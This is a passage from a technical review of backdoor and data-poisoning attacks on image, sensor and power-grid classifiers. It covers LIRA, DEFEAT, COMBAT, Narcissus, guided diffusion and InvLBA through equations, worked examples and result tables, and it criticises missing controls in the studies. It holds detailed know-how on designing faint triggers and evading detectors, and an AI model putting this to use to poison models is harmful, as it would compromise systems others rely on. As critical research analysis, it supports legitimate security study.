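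To test how natural the sunset images look, Cheng and colleagues also showed them to the models before poisoning. These models still classified between 55% and 88% of the images correctly. The test is also a rough clean-model control, because an unpoisoned model can have given the target label to at most 45% of the images. Most of the 98% success on CIFAR-10 must therefore come from the backdoor.

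The shortcut problem also affects triggers that combine several changes. According to *A4O* (2025), the victim may come to rely on just one of them. The remedy is to train it on correctly labelled images that contain only one change. Detoxification and the cross-trigger mode of Nguyen and Tran also train the victim not to respond to something close to the trigger.

### LIRA: a bounded pattern and its victim

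Doan, Lao and colleagues, in *LIRA* (2021), brought joint training and a truly faint trigger together. The triggered image is

$$T_\xi(x) = x + g_\xi(x), \qquad \|g_\xi(x)\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where the generator $g_\xi$ looks at the image and no pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon$. For a target label $t$, the attacker looks for

$$\min_\theta \sum_x \alpha L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta L\big(f_\theta(T_{\xi^*(\theta)}(x)),\, t\big)$$

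$$\text{where} \quad \xi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\xi \sum_x L\big(f_\theta(T_\xi(x)),\, t\big)$$

with $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$. The poisoning attacks of 2017–2019 had the victim's training as the inner problem and the attacker's search as the outer one. LIRA reverses this. The inner problem finds the best faint trigger for a given victim, and the outer problem finds a victim that is accurate on clean images and gives in to its own best trigger. An attacker can pose the problem this way only by choosing the victim's weights.

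In Doan and colleagues' method, the generator and the victim both lower the loss on triggered images, so they cooperate on that loss, as in BaN. The conflict is between the victim's own losses on clean and triggered images. Doan and colleagues nonetheless compare the training to a GAN and describe each generator update as adding harder poisoned examples.

#### One round with numbers

In a small example, the victim model has two input features and the weights $w = (2,\ 0.5)$. It gives the target label the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. Of the two clean images, $(1, 0)$ belongs to the target class and $(-1, 0)$ doesn't, so only the first feature differs between the classes. The trigger can change each feature by at most 0.3, and all step sizes are 1. Before the attack, $p$ is 0.119 for the image $(-1, 0)$.

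The first step updates the generator and keeps the victim fixed. The loss on the triggered image is $-\log p$, and its gradient with respect to the trigger is $-(1-p)\,w = -0.881 \times (2,\ 0.5)$. A step against the gradient gives the trigger $(1.76,\ 0.44)$, and clipping to the bound reduces this to $(0.3,\ 0.3)$. The triggered image is now $(-0.7,\ 0.3)$, its score is −1.25, and $p$ rises to 0.223.

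The victim then updates its weights while the trigger stays fixed. Each image contributes $(p - \text{label}) \times \text{image}$ to the gradient, where the label is 1 for the target class and 0 otherwise. The two clean images together contribute $(-0.238,\ 0)$, and the triggered image contributes $(0.544,\ -0.233)$. Subtracting the sum from the weights gives $w = (1.694,\ 0.733)$. This raises $p$ for the triggered image again, to 0.276, but lowers the victim's probability for the correct class of each clean image from 0.881 to 0.845.

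An attacker without feedback might pick the pattern $(0.3,\ -0.3)$. After the same training step, $p$ would be only 0.225, because the victim's second weight counteracts the pattern. More training would reverse that weight's sign, so in this example feedback helps the attacker early in training but makes no difference in the long run.

The attack succeeds when the score is above zero, which requires $0.3\, w_2 > 0.7\, w_1$. The victim has to give the irrelevant feature more than 2.3 times the weight of the feature that identifies the class. With a bound of 1 instead of 0.3, the generator's first step would already push the score above zero, so the attacker would have an adversarial example and wouldn't need a backdoor.

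A linear victim model has the same best trigger for every image because its gradient always points in the same direction. In a deep network, the gradient's direction depends on the image, so LIRA's generator can produce a different trigger for each image.

#### Two stages of training

Rapid alternation can converge slowly or get stuck, so Doan and colleagues kept two copies of the generator, much as Feng and colleagues had in Deep Confuse. One copy supplies the victim's triggers while the other learns from the victim's trial steps. After each pass through the data, the second copy replaces the first. Unlike Deep Confuse, LIRA doesn't restart the classifier each time.

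This was enough on MNIST, but on the other datasets the victim didn't reach normal clean accuracy. The attack therefore has a second stage after 50 passes, in which the attacker freezes the generator and continues to train only the victim, on clean images and on triggers that no longer change. The victim's feedback shapes the trigger only during the first stage, and the victim does much of its learning afterwards.

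#### Results

The baseline was WaNet, whose warping trigger follows a hand-designed formula. With a single target label, the results were:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, WaNet | Clean accuracy, LIRA | ASR, WaNet | ASR, LIRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 99% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| TinyImageNet | 57% | 58% | 99% | 100% |

A trigger designed without feedback already succeeds at least 98% of the time, which again leaves little room for improvement. Doan and colleagues also tried a harder task, in which the trigger moves every image to the next class in the list. The victim must recognise the true class to give the next one, so the ASR can hardly exceed clean accuracy. LIRA beat WaNet by four percentage points on MNIST, two on GTSRB, and one each on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

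The attacks differed more in visibility. Forty people who had learned how each attack works judged whether 25 original traffic signs and their 25 triggered versions were genuine. They were wrong 7.4% of the time with patches, 28.0% with WaNet and 50.4% with LIRA, which is no better than guessing.

LIRA's bound on the change to each pixel value was 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 1.3 levels on the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image file. Doan and colleagues found no significant difference in performance for bounds from 0.001 to 0.1. At 0.001, the change is at most about a quarter of a level, so rounding to whole levels when the image is saved would restore the original exactly. The paper doesn't discuss rounding, and its results for the smallest bounds probably apply only to an attacker who can feed unrounded numbers directly into the model.

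If feedback makes up for the faintness of a trigger, the attack success rate should stay stable as trigger strength changes, as it does here over a hundredfold range. But the paper has no ablation that removes or freezes the victim's feedback during the first stage, no clean-model control, and no comparison with a victim trained in the same way on random patterns with a bound of 0.005.

*Not All Prompts Are Secure* (2024) made a related comparison on vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier. The attack adds learned inputs, called prompts, to a pre-trained model and optimises a single trigger without a generator. The model has a clean mode and a backdoor mode. When fixed random noise replaced the learned trigger, accuracy on ordinary images in backdoor mode was very low, so the attack failed. Learning the trigger improved the balance between attack success and clean accuracy,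 which the attack success rate alone would not show.

### Hidden features and fainter patterns

An invisible trigger can still produce unusual features in the network's middle layers, which a defender can look for. *DEFEAT* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by adding a penalty to the victim's training. The method attached small auxiliary classifiers to some of the victim's middle layers and trained them on clean images. While the victim learned the backdoor, the penalty discouraged differences between the auxiliary outputs for a triggered image and those for the original.

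DEFEAT begins with a trained clean model, then alternates between optimising the trigger and updating the victim for 20 rounds. It directly optimises one faint noise pattern for all images, which makes its trigger method simpler than LIRA's. With 10% poison, the ASR was between 98.8% and 99.98% across three architectures and three datasets (CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ten classes of ImageNet). Clean accuracy was at most 2.2 percentage points below the clean model's. In one test on GTSRB, lowering the poison rate to 1% reduced the ASR from 99.0% to 93.7%.

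Another test on a ResNet-34 varied the strength of the pattern. The budget limits the overall size of the change and isn't comparable with LIRA's bound.

| Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 92.65% | 99.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 92.25% | 99.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91.05% | 97.93% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 5 | 84.29% | 99.91% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 3 | 82.63% | 98.98% |
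| ImageNet, 10 classes | 1 | 81.64% | 99.62% |

The ASR shows no steady trend, but clean accuracy falls with every reduction in the budget, as it did on GTSRB. Zhao and colleagues explain that the victim can distinguish stronger triggers from clean images more easily, so it loses less clean accuracy. The two-feature example has the same trade-off, because the victim has to take more weight away from the features that identify the class to respond to a fainter trigger.

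DEFEAT has no ablation of the victim's feedback either. All the attacks it was compared with, including BadNets and WaNet, also had an attack success rate above 91% at the same poison rate, so the comparison gives little evidence of what the alternation contributed.

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A backdoor attack method based on target feature enhanced generative network*, give the generator more information from the victim than a loss. They compute the gradients of the victim's output with respect to its internal features of clean images, which indicate how strongly each feature affects the output. They use these gradients to weight the features of images from the target class, then feed the result into the part of the generator that draws the trigger. They report that their attack outperforms the baselines, particularly at low poison rates. If feedback raises the ASR, the gain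 is likely to show at low poison rates, but comparing this attack with other complete attacks doesn't isolate the effect of the gradients.

### Joint training on power grids

The design has since been used on data other than photographs. Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, attacked a classifier that detects voltage faults in a simulated power grid. The classifier represents the grid's measurements as a graph and matches them with a text description of the grid's state. In this clean-label attack, the trigger generator, an autoencoder, trains jointly with the classifier and learns to make small changes that lead to the target label, "no fault".

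Clean accuracy fell from 87% to 84%. Jean and Kuniyilh don't report an ASR. They show instead that the F1 score for each type of fault falls when the trigger is present, and falls further as the poison rate rises from 10% to 40%. The F1 score combines missed faults and false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many triggered faults the classifier labels "no fault". The study also has no clean-model control and no version without feedback. The attacker doesn't have full control, but can take part in the training or supply data and receive loss information in return.

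*Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses joint training to attack models that forecast the output of small power sources such as solar panels. Its attack, GridTroj, first searches for the false forecast that would most damage the grid's operation, then trains a trigger generator and a forecasting model together to produce it. In one comparison, the forecasts it caused were closer to the attacker's chosen forecast than those from an earlier attack, and they led to a larger operating loss. The paper assumes the attacker has no access to the target model's architecture, weights or training details. Joint training needs gradients from some forecasting model, so an attacker without this access has to train a surrogate, and the trigger has to transfer to the target model.

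## Frozen classifiers as guides, 2022–2026

An attacker who can only supply training data cannot see the target model's gradients, so several teams trained their triggers against a frozen surrogate model that had been trained only on clean data. Keeping the surrogate's weights fixed avoids the instability of joint training, but it also changes what the triggers are optimized for.

### What the feedback rewards

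The generator is still trained to minimize the loss for the target label on triggered images, but its objective doesn't involve training a classifier on the poison, so it learns to make adversarial examples. Attackers hope this makes the backdoor easier to implant, because the victim will learn much the same features as the surrogate. The trigger would then already push the victim's predictions toward the target label, and the poison would only have to strengthen that effect.

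*Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2020) used the idea early, with a single adversarial pattern as the trigger for every video. Zeng and colleagues' Narcissus also optimises one fixed pattern on a surrogate. It reached an ASR of 85.88% on CIFAR-10 even when the surrogate had seen none of the victim's training data, compared with 3.21% for the best earlier clean-label attack with an arbitrary trigger.

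*Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a trigger positive if it moves an image toward the target label on a clean model, negative if it moves the image away, and neutral if it does neither. The paper's "trigger generator" is the frozen classifier itself. For each image, the attack takes repeated gradient steps to lower the classifier's loss for the target label, and clips the change to a bound.

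When the labels are correct, positive triggers have the drawback of making images easier to classify, so the victim learns less from them. If a trigger raises the victim's predicted probability of "bird" for a correctly labelled image from 0.98 to 0.995, the size of the loss gradient with respect to the "bird" score drops from 0.02 to 0.005.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers*, avoided this by giving their generator, a U-Net, a different goal for each kind of image:

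$$L = L_{\text{target}} + L_{\text{other}} + 10\, L_{\text{LPIPS}}$$

For images in the target class, $L_{\text{target}}$ is low when the frozen classifier assigns the altered image to the class it scored lowest for the original. Lowering this loss hides the real features, much as Turner and colleagues' perturbations did. For all other images, $L_{\text{other}}$ is low when the classifier assigns them the target label. $L_{\text{LPIPS}}$ penalises visible changes.

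Luo and colleagues tested the attack on ten ImageNet classes. They poisoned 5% of the training set, or about half of the target class, and fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-18 for one pass through the data. The attack success rate was 98.98%, compared with 41.29% for random noise with a larger bound, and clean accuracy fell from 98.32% to 97.98%. The frozen classifier was apparently the same pre-trained model that the victim then fine-tuned, so the trigger hardly had to transfer to a different model.

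### The clean-model control

A trigger that fools clean models will also fool many poisoned ones, whether or not they have learned a backdoor. The clean-model control measures this effect. Suppose a poisoned model gives the target label to 95% of triggered images from other classes, and a clean model trained in the same way gives it to 20%. Then 75% to 80% of the images succeed only on the poisoned model. The share is 75% if every image that fools the clean model also fools the poisoned one, and 80% if the 5% that fail on the poisoned model all fool the clean one. Poisoning therefore accounts for 75 to 80 points of the 95% attack success rate, apart from chance differences between training runs.

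Three papers give figures for both models. The poison rates are shares of the whole training set, and the bounds are out of 255.

| Trigger | Task and poison rate | ASR, clean model | ASR, poisoned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch, tested by Huang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 1% | 0.5% | 99.9% | 99.4 points |
| Huang and colleagues, positive trigger | CIFAR-10, 1% | 74.8% | 99.9% | 25.1 points |
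| Luo and colleagues, bound 10 | 10 ImageNet classes, 5% | 23.5% | 36.1% | 12.6 points |
| Luo and colleagues, bound 30 | 10 ImageNet classes, 5% | 41.4% | 99.0% | 57.6 points |
| Narisada and colleagues, bound 16 | 2 ImageNet classes, 6.25% | 99.8% | 100% | 0.2 points |
| Narisada and colleagues, bound 2 | 2 ImageNet classes, 6.25% | 63.8% | 79.4% | 15.6 points |

The first two triggers have the same attack success rate on the poisoned model. The patch succeeds almost entirely because of the backdoor, whereas the positive trigger would have worked about three-quarters of the time without one.

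*Fully Hidden Dynamic Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Narisada, Hidano and Fukushima, 2023) describes the most extreme case. Its attack optimises each image separately and has no generator network. It first alters an image from the source class, such as a unicycle, so that its features in a pre-trained network resemble those of a target-class image, such as a partridge. It then alters partridge images to resemble the disguised unicycles and adds them to the training set with their correct labels. The reported success rate was 100% at a 6.25% poisoning rate and 99% with no poisoning.

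Narisada and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and describe their attack as a generalisation of adversarial examples. They compare it with an earlier attack by Saha and colleagues, which uses a visible patch at test time. On the same tasks, the patch succeeded 55.1% of the time on poisoned models and 2.2% on clean ones. The newer attack has a higher success rate, but poisoning added 0.2 percentage points to that rate, compared with almost 53 for the older attack.

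When the trigger already succeeds on the clean model 99.8% of the time, poisoning can add at most 0.2 points, so this result doesn't prove that the poisoned images had no effect. With fainter triggers, poisoning did raise the success rate, but mainly where the trigger had some success without it. At a bound of 2, success rose from 63.8% without poison to 79.4% with 100 poisoned images and 90.2% with 400. At a bound of 1, even 400 images raised it only from 10.0% to 17.8%. In a separate test with 20 classes, poisoning raised success from 62% to 100% on the pair where the trigger worked least well on the clean model (unicycles misclassified as plungers).

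When Luo and colleagues relaxed the bound from 15 to 30, the rate on the poisoned model rose from 85.5% to 99.0%, while the rate on the clean model stayed between 41% and 46%. The stronger triggers were no better as adversarial examples, so the improvement probably came from what the poisoned model had learned.

Huang and colleagues also tested Marksman, a generator that Doan and colleagues trained jointly with the victim model. Its triggers succeeded on only 0.63% of images on a clean model, which counts against Doan and colleagues' suspicion that training the generator approximates a search for adversarial examples. A possible explanation is that the victim adapts to the trigger during joint training, so the trigger needn't exploit weaknesses that other models share. When Huang and colleagues used the same triggers to poison 1% of a new model's training data, the success rate was only 32.77%.

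#### Choosing the clean model

The clean-model control is fair only if the model tested is not the surrogate that guided the generator. A generator can exploit quirks of the exact weights it trained against, which would inflate the rate at which its triggers fool the clean model. Huang and colleagues trained two clean networks from different random starting weights, used one to make the triggers, and tested on the other. Luo and colleagues apparently tested on the surrogate itself, so their control probably overstates how well the triggers fool clean models in general.

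The choice of surrogate also affects the result. In another test by Huang and colleagues, with a bound of 8/255, triggers made with the victim's own architecture succeeded on 75.5% of images before poisoning and 96.5% after. Triggers made with an EfficientNet, a different architecture, rose from 40.9% to 81.6%. Poisoning added more to the success rate of the EfficientNet triggers (41 points, compared with 21), but they still succeeded less often.

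The trigger also has to be equally strong in both tests. Narcissus, for example, magnifies its trigger at test time, so its control would also need the magnified trigger.

Even a well-designed control gives only an average, so it doesn't show whether a particular image reached the target label through the backdoor or through an unrelated weakness. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), ordinary adversarial attacks on backdoored models often produced the target label, but success alone couldn't show which of the two a perturbation had used.

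The difference determines how much a defender can gain by removing poisoned images from the training set. Removing all of them would cut the ASR from 95% to about 20% in the worked example, but only from 100% to 99.8% in Narisada and colleagues' test at a bound of 16. In that test, the attacker wouldn't have needed access to the training data.

### Penalising triggers that fool clean models

An attacker can also build the control into the generator's loss. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this for a backdoor that the attacker can later remove. It assumes that the model's owner accepts requests to delete training data, as privacy law may require, and handles them with machine unlearning. This adjusts a trained model to reduce the influence of the deleted examples. After the attack, the attacker asks the owner to forget some of the poisoned images, which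 should remove the backdoor.

Their generator, also a U-Net, makes a smooth, faint pattern for each image. If $G(x)$ is the triggered image, its loss contains the term

$$L_{\text{non-adv}} = \sum_{(x,y)} L\big(f_{\text{clean}}(G(x)),\, y\big)$$

where $f_{\text{clean}}$ is a model that has never seen poison. The term is low when this model still gives a triggered image its true label, so it penalises the very behaviour that the basic frozen-surrogate objective rewards. It has a weight of 0.8, against 1 for each of the two main terms, which reward success on a backdoored model and failure after unlearning.

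The penalty can't work with a frozen surrogate alone, because the attack loss would fall when that model labeled a triggered dog "bird", while the penalty would fall when it labeled the same image "dog". Song and colleagues therefore train a second surrogate on the poisoned images, alternating with the generator, and compute the attack loss on it. The generator can then satisfy both terms only with a pattern that doesn't change a model's predictions until the model has been trained on poisoned data.

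Song and colleagues' attack reached an ASR of 98.36% on CIFAR-10 with a poison rate of 5%, apparently of the whole training set. COMBAT, a similar attack without the removal step, reached 98.53% in the same test. One unlearning method reduced Song and colleagues' ASR to 25.12%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 94.34% to 90.05%. A more thorough method reduced the ASR to 4.42% and clean accuracy to 82.93%. An owner would notice that larger drop in accuracy, which undermines the aim of leaving no trace.

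The low ASR after unlearning suggests that the trigger isn't simply an adversarial example, since adversarial examples would often fool the unlearned model too. This evidence is only indirect, because the non-adversarial term trains the generator for that outcome. The ablations remove the unlearning loss and the method for reconciling conflicting gradients but keep the non-adversarial term, so they don't show how much that term reduces ASR or the trigger's success on clean models.

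### A diffusion model steered by a classifier

A frozen classifier can also supply a different kind of feedback. Let $A(\theta)$ be the attacker's loss, which is low when the model gives triggered images the target label. If a victim with weights $\theta$ takes one training step of size $\eta$ on a poisoned image $p$ with label $y_p$, this loss changes by about

$$-\eta\, \nabla_\theta A \cdot \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(p), y_p)$$

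For gradients of a given size, the loss falls fastest when the two gradients point in the same direction, so gradient matching adjusts the pixels of $p$ to align them. The classifier stays frozen, but its feedback now shows how training on the poison would change the weights. To compute this feedback, the attacker has to differentiate a gradient, which Yang and colleagues avoided doing in 2017.

Lederer, Maimon and Rokach (2023) found in *Silent Killer* that this second kind of feedback matters. They used adversarial patterns as triggers in a clean-label attack and concluded that high success rates required making the poison with gradient matching.

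Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, combined gradient matching with an image generator. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps. At step $s$, a network estimates the noise $\hat{n}$ in the current image $x_s$, which also gives a rough preview $\hat{x}_0$ of the finished picture. Guidance adds the gradient of a loss on this preview to the noise estimate:

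$$\hat{n}' = \hat{n} + \kappa_s\, \nabla_{x_s} \ell(\hat{x}_0)$$

The model then removes $\hat{n}'$ instead of $\hat{n}$, which moves the picture toward a lower loss, with a strength set by $\kappa_s$. Souri and colleagues used two losses. A classifier's loss keeps the picture recognisable as, for example, a bird, so that its label is correct. A gradient-matching loss, applied at much lower strength, makes the picture useful as poison.

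They then altered the pictures with Sleeper Agent, an existing gradient-matching attack, limiting the changes to 16 out of 255, and kept the images with the lowest poisoning loss. The trigger was a random patch that never appeared in the training set, so in this attack the feedback shaped the poison but not the trigger. At test time, the attacker adds the patch to images from one source class.

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, averaged over ten random pairs of classes. The poisoning budgets are 0.05% and 0.1% of the training set, equal to 0.5% and 1% of the poisoned class.

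| Attack | 25 poisoned images | 50 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Hidden Trigger | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Sleeper Agent | 13.4% | 29.1% |
| Guided diffusion | 35.3% | 47.7% |

There is no reason to expect a random patch to fool a clean model, and the near-zero rates in the first two rows suggest that patches alone had little effect. Guided diffusion therefore probably succeeded because of a real backdoor, even though its success rate is far below those of adversarial triggers.

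Sleeper Agent also uses gradient matching, so the gain of about 20 points over it reflects better starting images and the selection of the best results, and doesn't measure the benefit of feedback alone. Souri and colleagues report no run that starts from diffusion images made without the poisoning loss, which would have shown how much the guidance contributed. The starting images clearly mattered for the Hidden Trigger attack. When the victim fine-tuned an existing model, 50 poisoned images gave that attack an ASR of 1.5% with ordinary starting images and 17.6% with guided ones.

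The advantage was smaller on three other architectures, where 50 images gave an average of 21.4%, compared with 12.4% for Sleeper Agent. Before the final alteration, people assigned 96.8% of the images to the intended class, compared with 93% of natural images. But the attacker needs a diffusion model trained on data like the victim's, and training it requires most or all of the training set and a lot of computation.

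### InvLBA: a trigger in latent space

Someone with few training images may use a diffusion model to generate more, which also gives an attacker who supplies the generated images a new way to poison the training data. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, found that existing clean-label attacks mostly did worse on generated images than on natural ones, and designed InvLBA for this setting.

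InvLBA uses Stable Diffusion, which works on a compressed representation of the image called a latent. Partway through the removal of noise, the attack changes the latent $z$ to

$$z' = (1 + w)\, z + b$$

The attacker learns $w$ and $b$ by minimising a frozen surrogate's loss for the target label on the resulting images. The same $w$ and $b$ are used for every image, but the change in pixels depends on the image. Backpropagating through all the remaining steps isn't practical, so training uses a one-step estimate of the finished image, as in guided diffusion. To make the poisoned images, the attacker limits the change to the latent and lets the model complete the remaining steps, which also makes the trigger less visible. When 20 people tried to pick out one poisoned image from five, they failed 80.2% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing.

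Xiang and colleagues added four generated images per original to six small datasets and poisoned 20% of the target class. The last column gives the highest ASR that any of the six older attacks reached on each dataset, with or without generated images.

| Dataset | Classes | ASR, InvLBA | ASR, best older attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, reduced | 10 | 98.3% | 12.5% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes, reduced | 10 | 72.4% | 40.9% |
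| CelebA, reduced | 8 | 97.6% | 75.2% |
| Pets | 37 | 69.1% | 32.4% |
| Caltech-101 | 102 | 53.2% | 19.5% |
| Cars | 196 | 39.9% | 21.4% |

InvLBA averaged 71.7%, 46.4 points more than Narcissus, the older attack with the best average. Its average gain over the best older attack on each dataset was 38 points. Xiang and colleagues attribute the low rate on Cars to the number of classes. A shortage of data may also have contributed, since Cars and Caltech-101 have only 30 to 42 original images per class, compared with about 100 in the other datasets.

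The trigger transferred fairly well to other architectures. With a ResNet-18 as the surrogate, the ASR against three other architectures was 74–85% on CIFAR-10 and 76–98% on CelebA. On ImageNet it ranged from 50% against a vision transformer to 84% against a VGG13, which was more vulnerable than a ResNet-18 victim.

Why the attack works is less clear. Xiang and colleagues start from a theoretical bound by Yu and colleagues, which suggests that poison works better when the trigger makes a clean model less confident in the true label of target-class images. On the ImageNet data, this confidence was 0.33 for existing attacks on natural images, 0.45 for existing attacks on generated images and 0.38 for InvLBA. By this measure, InvLBA should do worse than existing attacks on natural images, but its ASR was much higher. Its training loss also conflicts with this explanation, because it rewards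 confidence in the target label on all images, including those already in the target class.

An alternative explanation is that the trigger is partly an adversarial example, since its loss rewards adversarial examples. Xiang and colleagues don't report how often it makes a clean model misclassify images. A full control would measure this and also pass the test images through the diffusion model without the trigger, because regenerating an image can change its label too.

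### A "black-box" attack without poison

In *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, Chathoth and Lee (2025) attacked classifiers that recognise people or activities from the motion sensors in phones and wearable devices. They call the attack "black-box" because the attacker can observe the classifier's outputs but can't see its weights or change its training data. The frozen classifier that guides the attack is therefore the target model itself, running as an online service, rather than a surrogate.

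The generator is an autoencoder that takes a sensor signal and returns a small change to it. Its feedback is a loss that compares the target classifier's output with the attacker's label and penalizes the size of the change. The training algorithm backpropagates this loss through the classifier to the generator's weights, which requires a gradient that a predicted label alone doesn't provide. The algorithm neither uses a surrogate nor estimates the gradient from repeated queries, so the experiments apparently used more access than the threat model allows.

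The classifiers were trained only on clean data, so the attack's triggers are adversarial examples. The reported success rates against these classifiers were 91% on gait recognition and 98% and 97% on two activity datasets. Random noise between −1 and 1 succeeded 67% of the time on the second activity dataset but only 7% on gait recognition, where the generator's feedback had a much clearer benefit.

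Chathoth and Lee also retrained the gait classifier on signals with the generated triggers. The retrained classifier identified 94.1% of these signals correctly, but a new generator trained against it still succeeded 87% of the time. The attack had never relied on a backdoor in the classifier, so the attacker could repeat it without touching the training data.

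## Generators trained against a model that is learning the poison, 2023–2026

A frozen classifier has not been trained on the trigger together with the target label, so its gradients mostly lead a generator toward adversarial examples. From 2023 on, several teams let the guiding model train on the poison while the generator was still learning. In some attacks that model is a surrogate on the attacker's computer, but in federated learning it can be the target model itself.

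### How a learning model changes the signal

The generator's gradient has the same form whether the target model is frozen or still training. The attacker computes it from the loss $L(f_\theta(G(x)), t)$, where $G(x)$ is the triggered image and $t$ the target label, holding the model's weights $\theta$ fixed during the computation. When the model is still training, $\theta$ changes from round to round because the model keeps training on the generator's latest output.

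For example, a linear surrogate might have two input features. The first separates the classes and has a weight of 2. The second is blank in every clean image, like the dark corner of an MNIST digit, and has a weight of 0. If the surrogate is frozen, the generator gets no gradient for the blank feature, because changing it doesn't affect the score. If the surrogate is also training, this can change. Suppose the trigger happens to add 0.05 to the blank feature, and the surrogate gives the mislabelled image a probability of 0.1 for the target label. A training step of size 1 on that image raises the feature's weight by $0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.045$. The generator's next update then increases the feature's value, which makes the surrogate learn it faster. Patterns that are easy to learn therefore grow, even though the attacker never differentiates through the surrogate's training.

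In a clean-label attack, this loop starts much more slowly. The triggered training images already belong to the target class, so the model might already give that class a probability of 0.98, and the first step adds only 0.001 to the weight. The first feature, with its weight of 2, still has a far stronger gradient, and following it produces an adversarial example. A surrogate that is learning the poison lets the generator find easy-to-learn triggers, but the generator may still converge on adversarial ones.

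### COMBAT: a rehearsal of the victim's training

Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *COMBAT*, built such a loop for an attacker who only supplies a dataset. They describe a chicken-and-egg problem. The best generator is one trained against the victim, but the victim doesn't exist until someone trains it on the generator's output. Their solution resembles LIRA's alternation, with a surrogate in place of the victim. A round goes as follows:

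1. Take a batch of clean images and add the current trigger to some of those in the target class. Leave all labels as they are.
2. Update the surrogate on the whole batch, as the victim's owner would.
3. Add the trigger to every image in the batch and update the generator, with the surrogate fixed.

The second step imitates the victim's training. The third imitates the later attack, because the trigger now also appears on images from other classes.

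The generator is a U-Net whose output changes each colour value by at most $\epsilon$, normally 10 out of 255. Some detectors look for fine-grained noise, so the attack removes the finest detail from the pattern and slightly blurs the triggered image. The generator then minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)} L(f_\theta(G(x)),\, t) \;+\; 0.02\,\|\delta(x)\|_2 \;+\; 0.8\, L(h(G(x)),\, y)$$

where $\delta(x)$ is the pattern before blurring and $h$ is a classifier trained only on clean data. The first term is low when the surrogate gives the target label, and the second keeps the pattern small. The third, the adversarial avoidance loss, is the penalty on fooling a clean model that Song and colleagues later used with the same weight.

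Huynh and colleagues poisoned 5% of each training set, which on CIFAR-10 is half of the target class. The table gives the ASR for a victim with the surrogate's architecture, a type of ResNet-18, and for three victims with other architectures.

| Dataset | Same architecture | MobileNetV2 | VGG13 | Small vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.7% | 98.7% | 97.1% | 87.1% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 83.8% | 88.2% | 80.9% | 23.1% |
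| CelebA, 8 classes | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.6% | 99.8% |

When the poisoned model had the same architecture as the surrogate, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CelebA stayed within 0.2 percentage points of an unpoisoned model's. On the ImageNet classes, it rose from 85.0% to 88.6%. ImageNet's standard validation set has 50 images per class, so the rise is probably only 18 images out of 500. Small differences on this dataset therefore mean little.

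The transformer's 23.1% is too low to be noise. Huynh and colleagues suggest that 13,000 training images are too few for a transformer. But the model classified 81.2% of clean images correctly, so it had learned the task reasonably well without learning the trigger.

The COMBAT paper also compares its attack with earlier clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, in a standard test and two harder ones. The first column gives results for 5% poison, the second for only 25 poisoned images with a looser bound on the learned patterns, and the third for a bound of 4/255.

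| Attack | 5% poison | 25 images | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch with correct labels | 5.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Turner and colleagues | 65.7% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Sleeper Agent | 60.9% | 9.1% | 10.6% |
| Narcissus | 89.1% | 47.9% | 70.1% |
| COMBAT | 97.7% | 72.3% | 83.2% |

Narcissus is the most informative comparison because it optimises its trigger on a surrogate that never trains on the poison. COMBAT leads it by 9 points in the standard test, 13 with the tight bound and 24 with 25 images. Part of the lead may have other causes, since COMBAT adapts its pattern to each image, while Narcissus uses one pattern for all images and was tested without the amplification it normally applies at test time.

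#### Alternating training against a fixed surrogate

Huynh and colleagues tested the effect of alternation directly. They also trained the generator against a surrogate that had seen only clean data, and compared this version with the alternating one on CIFAR-10 at several bounds on trigger size, from about 0.01 upward. The alternating version had the higher ASR, and they link its advantage to small triggers, as one would expect if feedback makes up for faintness. They published the result as a graph and gave no numbers in the text.

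The paper doesn't state whether the fixed-surrogate version kept the avoidance loss. If it did, one term rewarded the target label on a clean model while another rewarded the true label on a second clean model. These two terms nearly opposed each other, and that conflict would have made the fixed version fail regardless of how much feedback helps.

Huynh and colleagues report exact figures for a second ablation, in which they removed the avoidance loss, kept the alternating training, and measured the attack success rate on poisoned and clean victim models.

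| Victim | ASR without the loss, poisoned | Clean | ASR with the loss, poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture as the surrogate | 94.7% | 91.3% | 97.7% | 6.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 93.9% | 92.5% | 98.7% | 13.7% |
| VGG13 | 93.2% | 79.8% | 97.1% | 4.6% |

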